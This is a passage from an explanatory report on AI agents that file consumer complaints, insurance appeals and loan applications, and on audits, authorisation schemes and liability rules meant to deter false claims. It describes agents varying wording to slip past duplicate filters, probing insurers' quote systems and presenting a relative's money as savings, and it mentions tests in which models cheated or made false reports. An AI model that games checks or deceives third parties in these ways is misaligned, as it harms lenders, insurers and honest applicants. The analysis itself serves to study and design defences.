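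The National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) describes several consumer groups' objections to the February notices. They argue that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require anyone to contact a credit bureau first. The notices also appear before people submit complaints about mortgages, debt collection and every other subject, so they may discourage people whose problems don't involve a credit report. After the June changes, the center's deputy director, Diane Thompson, accused the CFPB of "deliberately creating barriers" at the credit reporting companies' request.

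Requiring people to file a dispute before they complain has a practical weakness, because consumers and credit bureaus often disagree about whether a dispute was filed. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) compares their answers for complaints about incorrect information and failed investigations. About 90 per cent of consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Experian confirmed this at about the same rate or higher, but Equifax confirmed it in about 37 per cent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 per cent. Some consumers may be mistaken or lying. But if a bureau could return every complaint for which it had no record of a dispute, an honest person's outcome would depend heavily on that bureau's record-keeping.

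The rule is also harder on people than on agents. A person has to write the dispute, wait about a month for the investigation, then write a complaint and wait up to 60 more days, while an agent can file the dispute and schedule the complaint in the same minute. The identity checks should do more to stop companies that file in bulk under other people's names, though they won't stop an agent whose client confirms each code.

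Filters for repeated wording can also reject legitimate complaints. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes that the credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share wording, and that the CFPB has recognised the difficulty this creates when consumers draft complaints with ChatGPT. Two people with real errors in their credit reports might ask a chatbot for a letter, receive similar sentences and both be rejected. A credit-washing company can avoid the filter by telling its agent to vary the wording. The credit bureaus also reuse text, and the CFPB found that they had sent some replies, nearly unchanged, more than 1,000 times.

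### Health insurance denials and appeals

American health insurers and healthcare providers both already use AI. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues describe an AI "arms race" between them in a January article in *Health Affairs*, which they summarise in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026). In a 2024 survey of 93 large insurers in 16 states, 84 per cent used AI for some purpose. It helped 44 per cent of them to process claims and 37 per cent with *prior authorization*, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay.

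Insurers approve most of these requests. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people, approved over 93 per cent of them from 2019 to 2023. Patients and doctors appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because the letters explaining them are confusing. Appeals to these plans succeed fully or partly about 82 per cent of the time.

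As with appeals against a content filter, people choose which denials to appeal, so the 82 per cent figure doesn't apply to all denials. If they appealed one in ten (an invented figure) and all the others were correct, about 8 per cent of denials would be wrong.

AI could make appeals much more common. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes tools, some of them free, that combine a patient's medical information, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines into an appeal letter. Other tools predict which denials an insurer is most likely to reverse. These predictions could direct effort to patients who were wrongly denied, but predictions based on past reversals may also identify cases where an insurer gives in easily, whether or not the plan covers the treatment.

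KFF notes that AI-generated records of patient visits can also help providers choose billing codes that pay more. Using a higher-paying code is better presentation if the doctor did extra work that the old record omitted, but a false statement if the doctor didn't do that work.

Insurers' practices also raise concerns. Many plans must have a medical professional review every denial, but Mello and colleagues warn that an AI summary may suggest which decision is right before the reviewer has looked at the file. A tool trained on past denials can repeat the mistakes in them. In one federal case described by KFF, the Department of Labor alleged that a claims administrator had automatically denied claims in bulk without considering whether each treatment was medically necessary. The company settled and paid into a fund for patients. Where denials are that careless, an agent that appeals every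 one could make the system more accurate.

No public data show how often AI-written appeals succeed, or whether the use of AI by insurers has made their decisions better or worse.

### When a successful appeal shows gaming

A reversal rate includes all successful appeals, regardless of why they succeeded. In the invented cases below, an insurer refuses to pay for a spinal scan and then agrees.

| Why the insurer changed its decision | What the reversal shows |
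|---|---|
| A second reviewer read the same file and applied the plan's rules correctly | A wrong denial |
| The patient pointed out an exception that the first reviewer had missed | A wrong denial, corrected by contestation |
| The doctor added a record of six weeks of physiotherapy | A denial that fitted the file but not the patient, corrected by better presentation |
| The letter mentioned physiotherapy that never took place | A false statement |
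| The plan didn't cover the scan, but a fifth round of letters would have cost more than paying for it | Gaming through persistence |

If a denial letter mentions missing physiotherapy, the appeal could respond with a real treatment record or an invented claim, just as an applicant who learns why an employer rejected them could add a real or an invented skill to their résumé. The insurer can tell which it is by requesting the clinic's own notes.

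Persistence is harder to recognise from a single case, because honest people also write repeatedly when a company ignores them. One test is whether the insurer's reasons for the reversal refer to the patient's condition or the plan's rules. Another is to send a random sample of reversed cases to reviewers who don't know how many times the patient appealed. If they would have upheld most of the denials, the insurer is probably giving in to pressure.

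Patients with private insurance can take a denied claim to an independent reviewer after the plan's own appeal process. The reviewer doesn't save money by giving in, so its reversals are better evidence of wrong denials than the plan's own reversals, though a false medical record could mislead the reviewer too.

The Medicare Advantage figures come mostly from before AI-written appeals were common, so AI can't be the main reason that 82 per cent of appeals succeeded. If appeals now multiply and the success rate stays about the same, this would suggest that many people had been accepting wrong denials. It could also mean that overloaded insurers had stopped checking appeals, so the blind sample would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

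### What British ombudsmen report

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service decides disputes between consumers and financial firms on the evidence, whereas the CFPB mainly passes complaints on. An investigator gives an initial assessment, and a party who disagrees can ask an ombudsman for a final decision. In its evidence to the Mills Review, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had contributed to as many as 35 per cent of replies to initial assessments. The estimate came from an early analysis of a small sample, so the true share could be quite different.

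The service welcomes some uses of AI, which can help people organise a complaint, overcome a language barrier or express themselves when they find writing difficult. Clear submissions also save investigators time. But other submissions are long, incoherent or full of invented laws and ombudsman decisions. In some types of case, people who relied heavily on AI also took more entrenched positions, which affected how many cases went to an ombudsman for a final decision.

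Paid representatives cause the same problems on a larger scale. Some answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with a submission of about 200 pages that contained multiple errors. They can take up to 30 per cent of any compensation, and an AI-written submission takes little effort to produce, so they have reason to send one even if it only slightly improves their chances. The service then has to check every reference.

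The blog post *Generative complaints* also reports a broadly upward trend in complaints to a dozen other British bodies, covering subjects from housing and pensions to legal services. For the post, a journalist used freedom of information requests to obtain three years of monthly figures. None of the bodies appeared to have formally analysed the role of AI, although people who work in the field often mention it. Chatbots explain where to complain and offer to draft the letter, but the post acknowledges that people may also have more to complain about or be more willing to complain.

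These British accounts support the prediction that agents will make people more persistent, at least in some cases. They don't show that people win undeserving cases by persisting. The Financial Ombudsman Service reports the time it spends on AI-assisted submissions, but not whether the people who send them succeed more often. Since it examines evidence, many invented arguments probably fail. Those arguments still delay other people's cases, and a legal reference invented by a chatbot may damage an honest consumer's case.

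### What administrative records can and cannot show

Complaint records are useful for measuring volume, finding copied text and tracking changes in how companies respond. They are much less useful for determining whether the disputed information was true or whether an AI agent helped to dispute it, which are the two facts that matter most here. The CFPB's public data also lack a lasting identifier for each consumer, so researchers can't tell whether ten complaints came from one person or ten. The CFPB has stopped publishing narratives, so outsiders can't use new cases to repeat the analysis of copied complaints or the work of Shin and colleagues.

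The credit bureaus and lenders hold better evidence. A bureau could take a random sample of the entries it deleted after disputes and ask the original creditors for contracts and payment records. It could then estimate directly how many of the deleted entries were accurate, except where the records no longer exist. It could also follow the borrowers' later loans. If 5 per cent of all borrowers with a score of 660 defaulted, but 9 per cent of those who reached 660 through a deletion did, the deletions would have hidden real risk. If both groups defaulted equally often, the new scores would be about as reliable as other borrowers' scores, even if a few of the deleted debts were genuine.

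Shin and colleagues propose offering writing help on complaint forms. A regulator could isolate the effect of AI by offering this help first to a random half of complainants. Comparing relief in the two halves would show whether the help worked. Investigators would also have to check the facts in a sample from each half to learn whether the additional relief went to people with real errors or to people who had persuaded a company to delete accurate information.

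## Checking claims, identifying agents and assigning responsibility

A lender can check an applicant's claims before it pays out, whereas investigators who check a sample of complaints learn only afterwards who told the truth. If the lender checks well, it can tell applicants what would change its decision without making lying profitable.

### Data taken from the source

The most reliable check is to get a fact from someone other than the applicant. With the applicant's permission, a lender can read income and spending from a bank account, or get pay records from an employer or tax office. The form then needs no income box that an agent could falsify. In the simulation by Barsotti and colleagues, exact feedback was safe when detection was effective.

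This suits people with one employer and one bank account. It works badly for people who earn cash, have no account or run a small business with irregular income. A year of transactions also reveals far more about a person than their salary does. A lender can accept paper documents from applicants it works badly for, but it has to check them just as carefully, or agents will steer dishonest clients towards paper. An agent can also connect only the account that looks best and leave out one that shows gambling losses.

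### How often a lender has to audit

Where no outside source exists, a lender can audit a random share of claims and penalise people who lied. A liar who is caught loses the approval as well as paying the fine, so lying doesn't pay if

audit probability × (value of approval + fine) ≥ value of approval − cost of lying

Suppose approval is worth €600 to someone the lender would otherwise refuse, and the fine is €900. To deter lying, the lender has to audit a third of applications if false documents cost €100 to prepare, and 40 per cent if an agent produces them for nothing. The necessary rate rises by only about 7 percentage points, whereas in the earlier loan-score example cheaper gaming made half of the score useless. Audits remain effective because most of the deterrent is the risk of getting caught, which an agent doesn't reduce just by working cheaply.

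An agent does more harm if its documents fool the auditor. If audits miss half of all lies, the lender in the example has to audit 80 per cent of applications. An employer that can reject a liar but not fine them has to check everyone it selects, because a candidate who would have failed anyway loses nothing by lying.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) works out whom to audit when the gatekeeper knows some of the applicants' features and the applicants report the rest. If everyone above a threshold gets approved, the best policy is to audit everyone who could have gained by lying, all at the same rate. The gatekeeper should skip people who would pass whatever they reported, and always audit a report that cannot be true. Equal rates are best because applicants would otherwise choose whichever lie the gatekeeper checks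 least. A company whose agents apply for many clients would find that lie quickly by seeing which clients get audited, so a lender that expects agents has even more reason to keep the rates equal.

When the number of places is fixed, finding the best audit policy is NP-hard, but there is a guaranteed limit on how far auditing the winners at equal rates falls short of it. If a funder awards ten grants and the fine for lying is one and a half times the value of a grant, auditing four of the ten winners is enough to remove any gain from lying.

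### Cheap honest routes reduce the need for audits

Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, let applicants choose between lying and making a real change. An applicant who can qualify honestly gives up less by telling the truth. If approval is worth the same before and after the change, and lying is free, their condition for not lying becomes

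audit probability × (value of approval + fine) ≥ cost of the honest change

If the applicant in the example could qualify honestly by spending €150, auditing 10 per cent of applications would be enough, instead of 40 per cent. Less auditing is therefore needed when an explanation points people to an affordable improvement, which is a good reason to keep explanations specific.

A lender might spend part of its audit budget on helping people improve. In one illustration, spending *b* units on help divides the cost of improvement by *b* + 1. A lender with 101 units should spend 50 on help and 51 on audits, whether it wants to maximise its own profit or the number of people who improve. The two aims no longer lead to the same split if approval is worth more to some applicants than to others.

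Estornell, Chen and colleagues tested their policy in simulations with four datasets on incomes, law students and loans. Larger audit budgets led more people to improve and raised the gatekeeper's returns, while average fines rose and then fell. The euro example shows why. At a 20 per cent audit rate, lying still brings an expected €300, so people lie and a fifth of them pay the €900 fine. At 40 per cent, nobody lies, so nobody is fined. These results are a best case, because the simulated applicants knew the audit rate and responded perfectly, and the audits made no mistakes.

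Audits deter less lying when applications increase but audit staff don't. A lender with staff for 400 audits can check 40 per cent of 1,000 approved applications. If agents bring in another 1,000 false applications that pass, the same staff can check only 20 per cent, and everyone who submits a false application can expect to gain from it. The lender has to promise an audit *rate* and hire more auditors when applications rise.

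### Severe penalties or frequent checks

Auditors also accuse some honest people. Suppose the lender approves 1,000 honest applicants, and auditors wrongly accuse 2 per cent of those they check. If they check 40 per cent, eight people lose €1,500 each. If the lender raises the fine to €5,400, checking 10 per cent deters liars equally well, and two people lose €6,000 each. Honest applicants lose €12,000 in total either way, but with the higher fine the lender pays for 100 checks instead of 400.

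*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proves that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers few checks and the harshest penalty it can impose. If harm grows faster than the penalty, as when someone who loses €6,000 also loses their home, society does better with milder penalties and more checks. Checks beyond the rate that deters lying only add false accusations. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) raises the same objection to audit systems that rely on large fines. A regulator could therefore cap the fine and require a minimum audit rate.

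The burden can also fall unevenly. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, the US tax agency disproportionately audited people who claimed a tax credit for low- and moderate-income workers. Black filers are more likely than white filers to claim it, so the audits affected them more. A lender that audits only informal income would probably burden its poorer applicants more.

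A single audit rate won't deter everyone, because some people have little to lose. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that tolerating some gaming can be best when audits are costly. A lender also has to learn how much people gain from lying, largely from the audits. In the hardest one-feature case they analyse, halving the average loss from this learning can take eight times as many rounds. If a new agent changes what people can fake, the lender could have to start learning again.

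### True changes that an audit cannot catch

An audit tests whether a report is true, so it won't catch the many empty changes that are reported truthfully. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give an example in which approval is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so each percentage point of audit risk lowers the expected payoff from lying by 0.02. The table shows how much an applicant gives up to reach the cut-off by each route. The last row is an invented addition.

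| Route to approval | No audits | 5% audited | 40% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overstate income | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Overstate assets | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Hold a relative's money for a week | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Without the option in the last row, the applicant overstates assets at a 5 per cent audit rate and earns the credential at 40 per cent. An audit rate of 20 per cent would be enough to make the applicant switch to earning the credential, or 30 per cent if an agent made both lies free. With the last row included, the applicant responds to audits by turning to the relative instead. The price of that option is the same at any audit rate, because the money really is in the account on the day.

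The model of Estornell, Chen and colleagues would count the relative's money as recourse, because it assumes that a true change in an applicant's features also changes how good a customer they are. A lender could therefore find fewer and fewer lies and report that more applicants were improving, without any fall in defaults.

Lenders can make empty changes, such as briefly borrowing money from a relative, harder by requiring that a change last. If the relative could earn 5 per cent a year on €10,000, lending it to the applicant for a week means about €10 in lost interest, but lending it for six months means €250. A six-month requirement would also make someone who truly paid off a debt wait that long for a loan they may need now.

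A decision-maker can also ask about the change directly. Mortgage lenders often require a letter stating that a relative's contribution is a gift that the buyer won't have to repay. If the money is a loan, the letter is a false statement, which an audit can catch. But the lender has to think of the right question first, and an agent that reads the question can look for a trick it doesn't cover. The manipulation-aware rule in Kenya needed no such question because it gave less weight to features that are easy to change.

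### Fees, attempt limits and waiting periods

A fee for each attempt makes speculative applications less attractive. Suppose approval is worth €600 and a slightly altered application has a 5 per cent chance of passing. Another attempt is then worth €30 on average, so a €40 fee would deter it. Someone correcting a real mistake might have a 90 per cent chance and would still pay. If the lender refunded the fee to people it approved, the expected charge would be €4 for that person and €38 for the speculative applicant.

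A €40 fee works only for people who have the money to spare. Britain charged fees for employment tribunal claims from 2013, up to £1,200 for one person, and the number of claims fell by roughly two-thirds. When the Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017, it noted that a smaller share of claims had succeeded since the fees were introduced, so they had not simply removed weak claims. Agents could make the effect more unequal, because a company could pay the fee for clients whose cases it expects to win and take a share of the proceeds. The Digital Services Act rules out fees for appeals against platforms.

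A limit on attempts stops one applicant from searching for the cut-off, but it does little against a company that learns from many clients. Query limits used against model extraction have the same weakness. If each notice names only one problem, a limit also shuts out honest people whose applications have several, like the family in Arunkumar V's housing example. A lender that allows two attempts a year should therefore name every reason that would block approval, and shouldn't count an attempt that corrects the lender's own error.

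Waiting periods make borrowed money more expensive to hold, and they are hardest on people with an urgent need, such as a driver whose car has broken down. An AI agent can wait as long as necessary and apply to other lenders in the meantime, so a waiting period at one lender mainly restricts applicants who don't have an agent.

### The agents that insurers let in during 2026

Insurers and comparison sites began opening to customers' agents in 2026, on terms that varied widely. Insurify, an American comparison site, launched an app inside ChatGPT in February. The app gave only estimates because of concerns about privacy and security, and people had to visit Insurify's own site for full quotes, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurify's Founders Discuss Evolution of Insurance Shopping With AI* (2026). By August, the insurer Plymouth Rock had a ChatGPT plugin that let homeowners take out a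 policy without speaking to a human agent, according to Recamara's *Plymouth Rock's ChatGPT quoting plugin puts the agent channel on notice* (2026).

One company could block an agent that another welcomes. On 23 September, Insurify blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after it had shown customers prices without details such as coverage limits, deductibles and eligibility (Hemenway, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*, 2026). Insurify applies this standard to any agent, and offered to work with Meta on a version that met its requirements for privacy, security and informed choice. Within about ten days, Neptune, a flood insurer, was opening to agents such as Muse (Beinsure, *Neptune Insurance brings flood insurance shopping to AI agents*, 2026).

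By early December, Insurify and its competitor The Zebra had opened their marketplaces to personal agents. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) adds that another company, Buddy, was testing a service that let agents get a quote, take out a policy and pay. McGee's *Compare the Market launches AI agentic finance protocol* (2026) reports that Compare the Market was launching an open protocol in Britain for agents that shop for financial products.

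Insurify's dispute with Meta was about what customers see. A separate problem is whether an agent answers the insurer's questions truthfully, and easy quoting may make this problem worse. *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026) describes a home insurer that now lets ChatGPT request quotes through WebMCP, which lets websites offer functions directly to AI agents. An agent with such access could request quotes for the same house with different roof ages and learn which answer lowers the price most. The insurer would have to limit or record repeated quotes for the same house to notice this.

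These arrangements all concern insurance, where the insurer can check the facts again when a customer makes a claim. A lender has more reason to be careful because it hands over the money before any later check.

### Proof that an agent may act

Better systems for distinguishing useful agents from bad actors were among the most urgent issues in interviews by Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025), in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a report for the American research organisation FinRegLab. One technical approach adapts *delegated authorisation*, which websites already use to let one service act on an account at another, often under a standard called OAuth. For a loan, it could work as follows:

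1. The client logs in to the lender and proves who they are.
2. The client chooses what the agent may do and for how long. It might request offers and read decisions but not accept a loan.
3. The lender issues a digital key with those limits.
4. The agent presents the key with each request, along with a signature from the company that runs it.
5. The client or the lender can cancel the key at any time.

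This proves that the client authorised the agent, but not that what the agent submits is true. The email and phone checks on the CFPB's complaint portal don't verify what people submit either. It helps against gaming mainly because the lender can count attempts by client and by company, and hold the company to account.

Suspending agent companies over false statements could strengthen audits considerably. Suppose a company earns €50 for each approval and wins 2,000 approvals a year from one lender. Losing access for a year would cost it €100,000, so even a 1 per cent chance of suspension outweighs the €50 from one dishonest application. But the lender would have to allow for its own mistakes. If all 2,000 clients were honest, and the lender audited 40 per cent of them and wrongly accused 2 per cent of those audited, it would still record 16 false statements a year. It should suspend a company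 only for a clearly higher number, and let the company's clients apply by other means.

An agent that runs in the client's own browser can avoid identifying itself and pass as the client. Lenders will encourage this if they treat identified agents with suspicion, so identification needs to bring some advantage, such as a faster decision. Strict registration would also exclude small or homemade agents, including ones that disabled people or people with poor language skills need to apply at all.

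### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish rules stating how they intend their models to behave. Quick and colleagues describe two early rules for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, launched in 2025. The agent needed the user's approval for actions with significant consequences, and OpenAI trained it to refuse certain high-risk tasks, including bank transfers. OpenAI's revised *Model Spec* of October 2026 makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of five values, which also include honesty and harm minimisation. If a client wants an agent to put a false income on a form, faithfulness to the client's intent conflicts with honesty and harm minimisation.

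Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", including through technically true statements that create false impressions. The constitution also lists not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional. In a negotiation, Claude can represent one side but should be honest with the other.

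In a loan application, the rule on false impressions appears to forbid Claude from presenting a relative's money to the lender as the client's savings, even if every figure is accurate. An audit would miss this, so a model that followed the rule would add protection that the audit doesn't provide. The case is harder when a client only asks how to raise a score before applying, because Claude then says nothing to the lender.

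Models have fallen short of such rules in tests, as the die-roll experiments and the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. Neither is a good test of the current documents, because all the models involved are older. A direct test would give current agents a loan form and a client with a €19,000 debt who asks for €10,000, then record what the agents submit. Even a good result would apply only to the models tested, and a company could build its agent on an open model and train it to win approvals.

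### Who answers for a false figure

The applicant usually faces the first consequences. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's lending decision is a crime punishable by up to 30 years in prison. An applicant who never saw the figure their agent entered has a defence to that charge, but the loan contract may still allow the lender to demand early repayment.

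British consumer insurance law requires customers to take reasonable care not to misrepresent facts. If a careless answer reduced the premium from £500 to £400, the insurer can pay only 80 per cent of a claim. If the answer was deliberate or reckless, it can refuse the claim. Someone who lets an agent answer every question and never reads the answers has probably been careless, and an insurer might argue that they were reckless.

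The company behind the agent can be liable too. The US Credit Repair Organizations Act prohibits making untrue or misleading statements to a lender about a consumer's creditworthiness, or advising the consumer to make them. It covers statements that the company should have recognised as untrue or misleading with reasonable care, so claiming that the model invented a statement would be a weak defence. The ban on misleading statements might also cover some true but empty changes. It is less clear how far such duties extend to general-purpose agents, and Quick and colleagues list responsibility for agents' errors among the issues that most need settling.

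A sensible rule would hold clients responsible for false figures they supplied and agent companies responsible for figures their software invented. Applying it requires knowing where each figure came from. An agent could show the client the important answers before submitting them, flag any that differ from the client's records, and keep a log of what the client confirmed. Confirming the answers takes an honest applicant a minute or two. It might also deter some dishonest applicants, since people in the die-roll experiments cheated less when they had to spell out the lie.
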